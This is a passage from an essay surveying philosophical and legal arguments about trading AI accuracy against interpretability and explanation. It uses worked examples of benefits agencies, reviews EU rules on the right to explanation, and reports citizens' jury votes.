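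Hatherley and colleagues use London's own phrase to argue against him, saying that a preference for accurate black boxes may itself be a "lethal prejudice". But they don't want hospitals to reject opaque systems, which they think could bring large benefits. They also repeat Rudin's claim that interpretable models can often be just as accurate. Where that is true, London's argument doesn't apply, because it depends on the simpler model being less accurate.

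### Finding and correcting mistakes over time

Buijsman argues that explanations often lead to better results, setting aside at first whether people are owed an explanation regardless of the outcome. One argument is that people rely on advice more sensibly when they understand it, though experiments give this only mixed support. The other concerns what happens after a mistake.

A person who disagrees with a decision may be able to spot a wrong figure if they can see the data, but they can't challenge faulty reasoning without knowing what it was. Developers also find it easier to prevent a mistake from recurring if they know why it happened. A system that starts out less accurate but is easier to understand could therefore overtake a more accurate one.

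Suppose two systems each handle 1,000 cases a year, and their developers improve both over time. The opaque system makes 100 errors in the first year and 5 fewer each year after that. The interpretable one starts at 120 errors and makes 15 fewer each year. Both make 90 errors in the third year, and after five years both have made 450 in total. From then on, the interpretable system has the lower total. A test on the first day would have shown only that the opaque system was two percentage points more accurate.

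These rates of improvement are invented, and Buijsman cites no study that measured real ones. Simple models have helped in individual cases, such as Rudin's New York project, where engineers read the model and helped correct the data behind it. But developers can learn from an opaque system's mistakes too. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the moon's shape and colour made the reason fairly obvious. London considers it an advantage of computer systems in general that people can measure their accuracy and improve it step by step, which is harder with a doctor's judgment.

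Buijsman admits that hoping for precise repairs may be partly wishful thinking. Even if researchers find the part of a neural network that causes a mistake, changing it can have unintended effects. An additive model is easier to repair, because a developer can edit the curve for a single feature. The argument is therefore stronger for models people can read than for post-hoc explanations of models they can't.

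Explanations might also make doctors better at their work. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, imagine a doctor who plans one treatment while a system recommends another. She sees that the recommendation depends partly on the patient's ethnicity, looks into it and learns of a genetic risk she had overlooked. An opaque system could have given the same recommendation, but she would have had to follow or reject it without learning of the risk. Knowing about the risk may help her treat later patients, even when she doesn't consult the system.

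Lim and colleagues mention a real case of this kind. A model that predicted outcomes for cardiac arrest patients drew attention to their level of creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Researchers then included it in a new score for deciding who should receive a particular treatment. London's warning about mistaking associations for causes applies here, and Lim and colleagues agree that researchers still need to find out why creatinine matters.

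Having better-informed doctors could make up for lower accuracy, though Lim and colleagues claim only that it is one consideration to weigh against others. They also argue that transparency can reduce overreliance, and cite experiments, including the maze study by Vasconcelos and colleagues. They acknowledge that the effect in those experiments depended on the types of explanation and task.

### Who has to prove the benefit

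London could accept many of these replies without giving up his conclusion. He objects to a blanket preference for simpler models, adopted "without concrete assurance" of benefits that offset the risk. A hospital that could show its patients did better with an interpretable system would have that assurance. On the other side, Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results despite these difficulties, outcomes give no argument against using it.

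London disagrees with Hatherley and colleagues mainly about what to do before anyone knows which system produces better results. London puts the burden of proof on people who choose the less accurate system. Hatherley and colleagues reply that greater accuracy alone doesn't justify choosing an opaque system over an interpretable one. They report that Rudin would allow black boxes in high-stakes decisions only if no interpretable model can be as accurate.

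A trial could settle the matter, but the smaller the difference in cure rates, the more patients it needs. By the usual statistical standards, researchers could tell Hinton's cure rates of 80% and 90% apart with about 200 patients in each group. To tell 89% from 90%, they would need nearly 15,000 in each. A hospital choosing between two similar systems will therefore rarely have the proof that either side asks for.

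London puts the burden in a reasonable place when the difference in accuracy is large, because only a large benefit could make up for the extra errors. Accuracy is a much weaker guide when the difference is small. In the tumour example, the opaque system might detect 81% of tumours instead of 90%, while the interpretable one still detects 80%. If doctors then acted on 88% of the opaque system's warnings and 90% of the interpretable system's, patients would do worse with the opaque system.

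## The argument that people are owed explanations

Imagine two benefits offices that receive the same 1,000 claims. Both pay the same 700 people and refuse the same 300, 20 of them wrongly. A panel then rechecks every refusal and corrects the 20 errors. The first office tells each refused claimant which rule it applied and which facts it relied on. The second uses an opaque model, so it can tell claimants only that it has refused them.

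If only outcomes matter, the two offices are equally good. Explanations can help people find and correct mistakes, but here the panel corrects the same mistakes at both offices. Anyone who still thinks the second office treats people worse believes in a claim to explanation, a moral claim to know why someone made a decision about you, whatever the effect on outcomes. Philosophers have defended this claim in several ways and disagree about what an institution must explain and to whom.

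### Speaking up for oneself

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) begins with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which officials arrest and eventually execute a man who never learns the charge. Its real-world example is Washington, D.C., where schools used a complex, secret model called IMPACT to help decide which teachers to fire. The fired teachers could find nobody to tell them why they had lost their jobs.

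In Vredenburgh's view, these people lacked informed self-advocacy, which consists of three abilities:

- having a say in what the rules are
- planning ahead so as to meet the rules
- getting mistakes and unfairness corrected

She argues that this interest supports a right if it is important, widely shared and under threat, if explanations protect it better than the alternatives, and if nobody could reasonably reject the resulting burden. She thinks these conditions hold in institutions where some people have authority over others who can't realistically leave, such as courts, welfare systems and many workplaces.

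At the second office, a claimant with a part-time job can't find out whether she would lose the benefit if she worked an extra shift. She can't argue that the rule is unfair either, because she doesn't know what it is. The panel corrects the office's mistakes, but she has no part in the process.

Vredenburgh thinks people need two kinds of explanation. To challenge a rule or the way an official applied it, they need to know the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan, they need to know the rule and what people in their position can generally do to satisfy it. Evidence that something went wrong isn't enough. In 2012 and 2013 a young man named Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh doubts that most applicants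 with the same evidence would have known they had grounds to complain.

She would allow an institution to decide with a complex algorithm and explain its decisions with simpler rules that roughly describe it, so the model itself need not be interpretable. But people must also have free access to experts, such as caseworkers, who can help them use the explanation. Simple rules can be very useful, as they were with Robodebt, an Australian system for recovering overpaid benefits. It assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly, so someone who earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six appeared to have earned $1,000 every fortnight. The system could then demand repayment of benefits that the person had rightly received while out of work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing how the system had processed their own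 case.

Robodebt actually used that rule, but Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations applies to simple rules that only imitate an opaque model. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of LIME, a popular method that fits a linear formula to the model's behaviour around one applicant. The formula may be wrong for the next applicant, because a straight line can match a curve near one point but not everywhere. If a claimant changed her working hours to suit such a formula, the office might still refuse her again.

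Vredenburgh accepts that false explanations are useless or harmful. When the stakes are high and an institution imposes harms or distributes things people are entitled to, she would prohibit opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to comply. She would accept rougher explanations for other benefits, such as jobs, where it matters more that all applicants are equally well informed. Welfare payments are usually entitlements, so the second office would have to find rules that accurately describe its model or stop using the model.

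### Power that citizens can check

Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that the powerful owe explanations mainly to the whole political community. In Lazar's view, they must use their power for good ends, follow proper procedures, and have the right to hold that power. Lazar's publicity requirement adds that any reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether they meet these standards. The two offices get equally good results, but citizens can't check how the second one makes its decisions.

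Lazar argues that publicity is part of what makes power legitimate. In one of his examples, a town uses a secret random process to choose 1,000 residents who may issue fines for littering, and keeps no record of whom it chose. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter, the passer-by cannot tell whether the order is genuine. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give these residents any authority, even though it chose them.

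This example makes a stronger case for explaining who holds power than for explaining how a model works inside. The town could solve its problem by publishing a list of names, even if nobody understood the program that picked them. Most of what Lazar wants explained is similar. Citizens should be able to learn which rules a system applies, what data it was trained on, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a tiny change in the data would reverse a decision, and who authorised its use. An institution could establish much of this through records and tests, and Lazar thinks such explanations are already technically possible.

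He does see a drawback in relying on models that even scientists don't understand. He compares a community that relies on them to someone who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well. That person has less control over their life than someone who makes the same choices and knows why they are right.

Because the duty is owed to the community, an institution can sometimes meet it by explaining a system to elected representatives in private. This helps when publication would let people cheat, or when an army uses AI against an enemy. A private explanation to representatives wouldn't be enough for the second office, because Lazar counts due process among the proper procedures, and due process allows a person facing an adverse decision to see the reasons for it and mount a defence.

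Lazar also answers the objection that patients would prefer a treatment that works to one that doctors can explain. He says the same reasoning implies that people should be content with a wise and kindly dictator. He thinks medicine is unusual because trials can verify that a treatment works, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. Governments and companies often use AI where none of these conditions holds.

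### Planning a life

In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) imagines a system called GOV-1 that selects people for government jobs. It is fair, and no team of people or rival algorithm chooses better candidates. Applicants can ask for a second assessment that doesn't use AI, and the government takes responsibility for any mistakes. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers on its questionnaire, so a student who wants a government job can't tell whether to work for higher grades, spend a year abroad or stay in the student union.

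Vaassen argues that GOV-1 undermines the woman's autonomy, her ability to shape her life according to her own goals. It also makes her less responsible for the result, since people can hardly be blamed for failing to meet conditions they couldn't discover. The same is true of claimants at the second office if the model refuses them because of something they could have changed.

On this argument, affected people need to know which changes in the input would change the result, preferably before they apply. These patterns have to be reliable. For example, it is worth knowing that a university degree is almost always necessary, but not that a username without numbers raises the chances of one small group of applicants by 0.02%.

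Developers can look for such patterns by varying an opaque model's inputs and recording its outputs, so Vaassen doesn't require an interpretable model either. He acknowledges that this method can mistake a correlation for a cause. He also discusses Rudin's objection that the smallest change on paper may not be the easiest for a particular person. For example, families might differ in whether they find it easier to earn more or to move house. People therefore need several options, and Vaassen leaves open whether developers can provide them in practice.

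Vaassen's argument is strongest when decisions depend on things people can change. It gives little support to someone the office refused because of her age, although she might still want to check that it had her date of birth right. Telling people what counts can also change their behaviour in unhelpful ways. If students learn that GOV-1 favours members of debating clubs, many may join just to improve their applications, and membership will then be a weaker sign of their ability to argue.

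### Choosing a treatment

Buijsman describes an argument by the philosopher Berman Chan that doctors can't treat patients effectively, or respect their dignity and autonomy, unless they can explain a diagnosis or recommended treatment. For instance, a system might recommend the treatment that gives a patient the longest life when she would rather have a shorter one with less pain. If her doctor doesn't know why the system recommended it, she may agree to it without realising that she could have chosen less pain over a longer life.

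Some of Chan's reasons concern outcomes, such as whether patients keep taking their medicine. His argument about respect would apply even if every patient recovered equally well. Chan allows doctors to use an opaque system when a patient is in desperate need, or when they can confirm its answer themselves, as a writer checks a spellchecker's suggestions. Otherwise, he thinks they should avoid it.

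Lithium is one of London's examples of a treatment that nobody fully understands, but doctors can still tell a patient why they recommend it. She has a particular condition, and lithium helped people with that condition in trials. When an opaque AI system makes the diagnosis, the doctor can cite the system's record but may not be able to say what in the patient's own case led to the diagnosis. *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* (Kim and Routledge, 2021) applies a related idea to business, comparing explanations to informed consent as a way of assuring people that they can trust a company.

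| Argument | What needs explaining | To whom | Can the model be opaque? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vredenburgh | The rules, the reasons for them and how to meet them | People subject to an institution they can't avoid | Yes, if simpler rules describe it well enough |
| Lazar | How the system decides and who authorised it | Mainly the political community | Yes, at some cost to self-government |
| Vaassen | Which changes would alter the result | People whose lives the decision affects | Yes, if tests find reliable patterns |
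| Chan | The diagnosis and recommended treatment | The patient | Only in desperate cases, or if the doctor can confirm the answer |

### Whether there is a right to explanation

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation. They consider the most popular versions of the right, including rights to an explanation of a particular official decision and of a whole automated system. They argue that in each version the explanation is unnecessary, impossible to obtain or not the best way to get what people really want. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar areas of science policy.

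The example of the two offices partly supports them. The panel can correct mistakes without explanations, and claimants who want to plan would gain more from rules published in advance than from a letter after a refusal. But the second office can't publish its rules, because nobody knows what rules its model follows. People may not need a right to individual explanations where other protections work well, but an opaque model can remove one of those protections.

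Cordasco and Véliz question whether self-advocacy can support a general right to explanations. To help people defend their interests, an explanation has to be true and they have to be able to check it. Cordasco and Véliz argue that these requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where people discover the right criteria as they go. An editor may recognise a good novel without being able to give reasons that its author could verify. If she relied only on facts anyone could check, such as the sales of the author's last book, she would probably choose worse novels. The objection is weaker for benefit claims, because the law sets the criteria beforehand. Cordasco and Véliz also think that organisations sometimes owe people detailed explanations for other reasons, namely legality, fairness and trust.

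Babic and colleagues would replace explanation with justification. An explanation gives the reasons that actually led to a decision, whereas a justification gives good reasons for it. If an algorithm decides who receives donated organs, they think it matters more whether the resulting distribution is morally acceptable than how the algorithm produced it. They imagine a transparent and otherwise fair algorithm that makes patients who drive red sports cars less likely to get a fair allocation. Understanding this algorithm would make people trust it less, so understanding doesn't guarantee trust.

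That is true, but people can object to the sports-car rule only because they can see it. They might keep trusting an opaque model with the same flaw. A justification can also have nothing to do with how the actual decision was made. The second office might find a good reason to refuse a claimant after its model had refused her for a bad one. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, point out that people who want to contest a decision need to know both its rationale and how the system works. Vredenburgh's explanations already include the reasons for a rule, so the two sides disagree less than their terms suggest.

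### Publishing aims, tests and error rates

Another response is that institutions owe people information about a system, but not an explanation of how it works internally. Buijsman describes two such proposals, one by Loi and colleagues from 2021 and his own from 2024. An institution would publish what the system is for, how developers turned that purpose into something measurable, and how well the system achieves it. The published information could include error rates, results for different groups, and how often human reviewers catch mistakes.

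Publishing this information would achieve much of what Lazar wants. For example, if the designers of the American health algorithm had stated clearly that it predicted cost, critics could have objected to that choice without reading the code. An institution can publish all of this information about an opaque model without making the model less accurate.

But publication doesn't explain individual decisions. Without the panel, a refused claimant at the second office could learn that one refusal in 15 is wrong, but not whether hers is. At the first office, she might read that her savings were over the limit and see that the office had confused her with someone else. Buijsman therefore thinks that publication lets people challenge a whole system but doesn't give them what they need to challenge a particular decision.

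### The people who suffer the extra errors

So far the two offices have made the same mistakes. Suppose instead that there is no panel, and that the first office can give reasons only by using a simpler model, which wrongly refuses 30 people instead of 20. Ten more people then lose money they are entitled to so that everyone refused can have an explanation, and those ten might reasonably prefer the money to an explanation.

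None of these philosophers thinks explanations must always come first. Vredenburgh thinks banning all complex procedures would sacrifice too much, partly because accurate algorithms can help distribute benefits fairly. Lazar accepts that an extremely valuable goal can override the need for legitimacy, and Vaassen says that transparency shouldn't be pursued regardless of what is lost. The second office may not need a simpler model to explain its decisions. It could rerun its own model with different figures and tell claimants what would have changed the result, without making any more mistakes.

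### Explaining the decision instead of the AI

Buijsman proposes a way to use opaque systems without giving up explanations. The final decision is what must be explainable, and a person can often explain it without mentioning the AI that helped them.

One of his examples is a system for patients who may have sepsis. It suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the uncertainty, rather than predicting whether a patient has sepsis. The doctor then makes the diagnosis from the test results and can use them to explain it to the patient, although nobody can explain why the system suggested those tests.

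Another example, which Buijsman takes from Zerilli and colleagues, is a health insurer that uses AI to sort claims. If the system gives a claim a high enough score, the company pays it automatically. An employee decides the rest without help from the AI, and is told only that they are complicated cases. The employee approves many of these claims too, and can give the reasons for any rejection.

A benefits office could work the same way. Its model might approve 600 of the 1,000 claims, and officials would decide the other 400, refusing perhaps 300. Everyone refused would get a real explanation, and the 600 people approved by the model would have little reason to complain.

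Under this arrangement, the office gives up any extra accuracy the model would have had on the 400 harder claims. If officials get 40 of them wrong and the model would have got 20 wrong, requiring explanations leads to 20 more mistakes. The 400 claimants also wait longer, and nobody can tell them why the model didn't approve their claims. If most of them belong to one ethnic group, the sorting itself needs explaining. Buijsman treats the refusal as the decision that matters, but Lazar's standards would cover the sorting too. Similarly, a doctor using the sepsis system can explain what the tests showed, but perhaps not why nobody tested for the disease the patient actually had.

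The proposal fails if people merely approve what a system recommends. Suppose a model recommends refusing a claim, and an official has three minutes to agree or disagree. She agrees, and writes to the claimant that his proof of address was incomplete. That isn't why she refused the claim if she would have paid it on the same evidence had the model recommended payment. The claimant could then send complete documents and be refused again.

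Buijsman wants institutions to avoid this arrangement, in which the system's output is nearly the final decision and people only check it. An office could test whether its staff work this way by giving different officials the same files with opposite recommendations. If their decisions mostly followed the recommendations, the reasons in their letters would not be trustworthy explanations.

### What European law requires

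The European Union has made part of the moral claim a legal duty. Its data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an entirely automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them, according to Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this entitled people to an explanation of a particular decision.

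The EU's Court of Justice settled much of that dispute on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that people in this position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula isn't enough. The Court suggested that telling someone how far different data would have changed the result could be enough, which is close to what Vaassen asks for. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

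The ruling does not require an interpretable model. But the words "actually applied" are a problem for methods like LIME, which only approximate the model. Rerunning the model itself with different data avoids this problem.

Vaassen worried that a company could escape the GDPR's duties by giving a person a minor role in its decisions. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. An institution might therefore still have a duty to explain its decisions even if officials routinely approve the model's output.

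Vaassen also criticised a draft of the EU's AI Act for offering explanations to the organisations that use AI but not to the people affected. Article 86 of the final Act partly corrects this. It lets people ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of a decision, if the decision seriously affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies to decisions that rely on most of the systems the Act lists as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Unlike the GDPR's rule, Article 86 also covers decisions that are only partly automated.

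Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses that Article 86 concerns, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it is unclear whether people can already rely on it or must wait until December 2027.

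Neither the GDPR nor Article 86 of the EU AI Act makes an exception for accurate systems. The GDPR allows limits that protect other people's rights, including trade secrets, and Article 86 does not apply where other EU or national law restricts the right to an explanation. A lender can't refuse to explain a decision just because its model makes fewer mistakes than one it could explain, but it can keep the more accurate model if it finds a truthful way to explain the decisions.

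## How to weigh understanding against performance, and who should decide

Suppose a benefits agency has to choose between an opaque system and an interpretable one to handle 10,000 claims a year. The opaque system gets 600 claims wrong and the interpretable one 800. To keep this invented example simple, every error is a wrongful refusal, and the agency refuses about 3,000 people with either system. People who know why the agency refused them write better appeals, so the number of errors that remain depends on how much the reasons help:

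| | Wrong at first | Share corrected on appeal | Wrong after appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque system | 600 | 10% | 540 |
| Interpretable system, if reasons help a lot | 800 | 40% | 480 |
| Interpretable system, if reasons help less | 800 | 25% | 600 |

If appeals correct 32.5% of the interpretable system's errors, the two systems leave the same number of people wrongly refused money they are entitled to. If appeals correct 40%, the interpretable system leaves fewer people wrongly refused and also gives everyone reasons, so the agency faces no trade-off. If appeals correct only 25%, it leaves 60 more people wrongly refused, and the agency has to weigh that harm against everyone's claim to know why it decided as it did.

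An agency near that figure should measure how many errors appeals correct before it argues about values. If it knows only that appeals would correct between 20% and 45% of the interpretable system's errors, that system could leave 440 to 640 people wrongly refused. A trial of a few months would narrow the range. The agency should also count delay. In the 40% case, 320 people get their money only after an appeal, compared with 60 under the opaque system. If late payment is more than about 23% as bad as no payment, the opaque system does less harm overall, and the conflict between understanding and performance returns.

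From here on, the correction rate is 25% and the agency pays people while it considers their appeals, so delay does no harm. Nobody has found a truthful way to explain the opaque system's decisions. The agency could choose between the systems in at least four ways.

### Adding up harms and benefits

The agency could give every harm a number and choose the system with the smaller total. Let e be how bad it is to go without reasons, as a fraction of how bad it is to be wrongly refused. The interpretable system is then better if

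number of people who would go without reasons × e > 60.

If only the 3,000 people refused need reasons, e has to be more than 2%. If all 10,000 claimants need them, 0.6% is enough. The figure of 600 already includes the help that reasons give with appeals, so to avoid counting that help twice, e covers only their other benefits, such as letting people plan.

Anyone who uses this method has to say how many wrongful refusals an explanation is worth, which is uncomfortable but useful. The method goes wrong when small harms to many people outweigh a serious harm to a few. Suppose going without reasons is only annoying, 1% as bad as a wrongful refusal. Across 10,000 people, the annoyance adds up to as much harm as 100 wrongful refusals. The interpretable system would wrongly refuse 60 more families, so by this method the agency should choose it. Those families would lose their rent money to spare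 everyone else an annoyance, and many people would reject that result even if they had agreed to the numbers.

There may also be no right number for e. *Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) discusses the view that some values have no common unit. If one unit measured both having children and taking beach holidays, a parent's attitudes to the two would differ only in degree. Chang says that if many values lack a common unit, cost-benefit analysis is at best an inaccurate picture of what is at stake. But people can compare things without a common unit. They can see, for example, that a lifetime's achievement adds more to a life than a slice of apple pie, or that 2,000 extra wrongful refusals would be too many.

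### Treating explanation as a constraint

Alternatively, the agency could discard every system that can't give people the true reasons for its decisions and take the most accurate of the rest. It would then choose the interpretable system. This method suits those who believe people have a claim to an explanation. Courts similarly hold a hearing even when the evidence looks strong.

But the method would give the same answer even if the interpretable system left 2,000 more people wrongly refused. It would also require a hospital to reject Hinton's imaginary AI surgeon, despite its higher cure rate. The philosophers who defend a claim to explanation mostly allow exceptions when the loss in performance is extreme. Somebody then has to decide how many errors justify an exception, which still requires weighing errors against explanations.

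### Requiring a minimum of each

A third approach is for the agency to set minimum standards for both performance and understanding. It might require that no more than 650 people remain wrongly refused and that everyone refused learns the main reasons. Only the interpretable system meets both requirements.

If the limit were 550, neither system would pass. The agency would have to keep its human officials, improve one of the systems or correct more errors in some other way. For example, about one in five of the interpretable system's refusals is still wrong after appeals, so officials who rechecked 235 of them at random could find about 50 errors and bring the total down to 550. If the agency instead chose the option with the smallest total harm, it would never reject both systems unless the list included another option.

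This method depends heavily on where the agency sets the limits. If the limit is 650 wrongful refusals, a system with 650 passes and one with 651 fails. The method also can't choose between systems that both pass. Suppose another system gives brief but adequate reasons and wrongly refuses only 300 people, while the interpretable system wrongly refuses 600. Both pass, so the agency would need some other method to see that halving the number of wrongful refusals is probably worth the shorter explanations.

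### Ranking the values by context

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that whether accuracy or understanding comes first depends on the type of decision. One of their examples is RhythmAnalytics, a neural network that detects more than 15 kinds of irregular heartbeat from recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They think accuracy matters a lot for a diagnosis like this, and understanding matters less if the opaque system is more accurate.

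They contrast this with a system that uses predictions about kidney damage to allocate a limited number of dialysis machines. In that case they would use an interpretable model from the start, with procedures and reasons settled in advance, even if it were less accurate. They call the lost accuracy "the price we pay for procedural fairness".

Babic and colleagues don't think regulators should compromise by requiring post-hoc explanations of opaque medical systems. They think such explanations give people a false impression of understanding, and note that changing a few pixels in an image can produce a very different explanation. For higher-risk devices, they want more emphasis on clinical trials that show how well a device works for its intended users. Most AI devices on the American market in 2021 were allowed onto it because they were substantially equivalent to an existing device, usually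 without a trial. Babic and colleagues also suggest letting people change a system's inputs to see how the output changes.

Benefit claims are hard to place in this ranking, so two officials could accept it and still choose different systems. Deciding whether someone is entitled to money resembles a diagnosis, because there is a right answer and an error can do serious harm. It also resembles allocating dialysis machines, because an institution is distributing something that people need. But giving a dialysis machine to one patient can leave another without treatment, which doesn't normally happen when a claimant is paid.

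A ranking also leaves open how much of one value to give up for the other. Suppose a hospital could save 80 patients by allocating its dialysis machines with a readable rule, or 95 with an opaque system. Fifteen lives is a lot to lose for a transparent procedure. Patients who died under the readable rule could also have called it unfair, since machines that would have saved them went to people who benefited less.

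Fazelpour cites Babic and colleagues as an example of going directly from which value matters most to which model people should use. This is a mistake because choosing a value doesn't establish which model best achieves it. The benefits agency could make this mistake if appeals corrected 40% of the interpretable system's errors. An official who put correct decisions first might choose the opaque system for its accuracy score and leave 540 people wrongly refused instead of 480.

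### When neither choice is better overall

After trying all four methods, the agency may still think that neither system is better overall. Chang argues that such choices are hard because the options are "on a par", meaning that people can compare them, but neither is better and they aren't equally good. On this view, the difficulty isn't merely that people lack information, that the values have no common unit or that the options can't be compared.

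Her argument for this applies to the agency's choice. Suppose a panel studies both systems and judges that neither is better. An engineer then improves the opaque system so that it leaves 539 people wrongly refused instead of 540. The new version is clearly better than the old one. If the old version and the interpretable system were equally good, the new version would also be better than the interpretable system. But the panel may reasonably still think that neither the new version nor the interpretable system is better. In that case, the original systems weren't equally good.

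Chang thinks options can be on a par when they are very different in kind but in the same neighbourhood of overall value. The two systems might be in the same neighbourhood if one made 60 more wrongful refusals than the other, but they would not be if it made 2,000 more.

A sceptic could say that one system is better and the panel can't tell which. Chang replies that people are the authority on what matters in some choices, such as whether lemon sorbet or apple pie tastes better to them right now. Someone who has tasted both has all the relevant information, yet may find neither better, even with whipped cream added to the pie. This reply is less convincing for a benefits agency, because officials aren't the authority on how badly a wrongful refusal affects someone else. They may lack information, and talking to claimants could help.

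If the systems were equally good, the agency could toss a coin. But Chang says in *Human in the Loop!* that in a hard choice, the options themselves never make a coin toss permissible. A system that is slightly more accurate than another and on a par with it in every other respect isn't necessarily better overall.

Chang thinks people can respond to a hard choice by committing to something one option offers, which gives them a new reason to choose it. Someone torn between philosophy and law might commit to a life of intellectual excitement, and would then have most reason to become a philosopher. People can also drift into an option because it is easiest, which Chang considers rational too.

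In the same way, one agency might commit to answering to the people it refuses, and another to leaving as few people as possible without money. On Chang's account, neither is necessarily making a mistake. An agency would be drifting if it bought the opaque system because its usual supplier offered it. Drifting is harder to excuse in a public body than in someone choosing a career, because other people live with the results. Chang's theory explains how a person can choose rationally when the reasons don't settle the matter, but it doesn't address who may make such a choice for 10,000 claimants.

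*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) applies Chang's ideas to the design, training and deployment of AI systems. However, it treats uncertainty about values as a problem of vagueness, which Chang rejects as an explanation of hard choices because people may settle a vague term arbitrarily. If "adequate reasons" is merely vague, the agency's officials can pick any sensible definition, but they still wouldn't know whether those reasons are worth 60 wrongful refusals.

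### Whether the choice needs moral values

Many philosophers think that nobody can choose between accuracy and interpretability without making a moral judgment. They rely on the argument from inductive risk, which goes back to a 1953 article by Richard Rudner. It can be put in four steps:

1. Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis completely certain.
2. Scientists therefore have to decide how much evidence is enough to accept it.
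3. How much is enough depends on how bad it would be to accept a false hypothesis or reject a true one.
4. Judging how bad those mistakes would be requires moral or social values.

For example, a scientist should want stronger evidence that a drug is safe than that a paint will last ten years.

The philosopher Justin Biddle applied this argument to models that predict reoffending. As Grote and Buchholz explain, Biddle finds value judgments throughout a model's development, from defining the problem and selecting the data to presenting the results. One is how to balance accuracy against interpretability. Biddle claims that some of the trade-offs would remain no matter how far research advanced, but he doesn't commit to which ones.

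Grote and Buchholz agree that machine learning models aren't free of values, but they think people can sometimes settle this trade-off without appealing to moral values. They distinguish moral and social values from epistemic values, which help people reach true beliefs. Accuracy does this directly, while interpretability does it indirectly, for instance by helping people detect bias or compare a model's reasoning with their own. If both serve knowledge, a well-specified purpose may show which one serves it better, and the choice is then no longer hard.

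AlphaFold is their main example of a case where accuracy clearly comes first. They describe its purpose as predicting increasingly complex protein structures as accurately as possible. Given that purpose, they think scientists can choose the model that predicts best without consulting moral values.

But somebody chose that purpose. Suppose one laboratory wants to find drugs quickly and another wants to learn why proteins misfold in certain diseases. The first might prefer the most accurate model, and the second might accept worse predictions from a model that revealed more about the mechanism. A government that can fund only one of them has to consider which patients each would help and how soon, and those are moral questions.

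Grote and Buchholz could reply that both laboratories should use AlphaFold as things stand, because no readable model would explain folding anyway. The reply is good, but it works only because interpretability currently offers so little in this case. It doesn't help when each option offers something valuable, as in the benefits example. If the agency's purpose is to pay as many entitled people as possible, the opaque system is better because it pays 60 more of them. If its purpose also includes letting people contest refusals, the interpretable system may be better. Specifying the purpose settles which system to use only because the purpose now includes the moral judgment.

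Their argument also treats interpretability purely as a way to gain knowledge. People who think claimants are owed reasons don't base that view on whether reasons lead to more true beliefs. Facts about which system is better for knowledge therefore couldn't show that the view is mistaken, or that avoiding 60 wrongful refusals matters more than giving claimants reasons. Grote and Buchholz accept that some trade-offs may have no purely epistemic solution, and see their method as a way to find out when people need moral values to resolve them.

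Their proposal is still useful for dividing up the work. If a parliament has decided what a benefit is for and what the agency owes to the people it refuses, engineers can find out which system serves that purpose best without adding their own moral views. The engineers' work still depends on a moral choice, but people with the authority to make that choice have made it openly.

### What people choose when researchers ask them

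In February 2019, two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that made the decisions less accurate. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes the results. Each jury had 18 members, chosen from 451 applicants to resemble the population of England. They met for five days, questioned expert witnesses and discussed four situations in small groups before voting anonymously.

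In each situation, jurors chose one of three systems. The first gave a full explanation but was less accurate than a human expert. The second matched an expert and gave a partial explanation, showing which factors mattered but not how. The third was more accurate than an expert and gave no explanation. The two juries together voted as follows:

| | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
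|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys for transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting for jobs | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors agreed with Babic and colleagues that context matters, but disagreed about which cases call for an explainable system. Donor kidneys are scarce, like dialysis machines, yet 92% of jurors chose the more accurate system, even though it couldn't provide explanations. Many thought this system was also fairer, and that better matches would waste fewer kidneys.

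One group compared a transplant to winning the lottery, where people only need to know that they have won. That is true for the patient who gets the kidney, but a patient who is passed over may want to know why. One juror worried that the data would favour people who were already healthier.

Outside healthcare, jurors wanted explanations partly so people could do better, for example by improving a job application or working on whatever had led them to offend. They also worried more about bias. In recruitment, they gave accuracy little weight because they doubted there was always one best person for a job.

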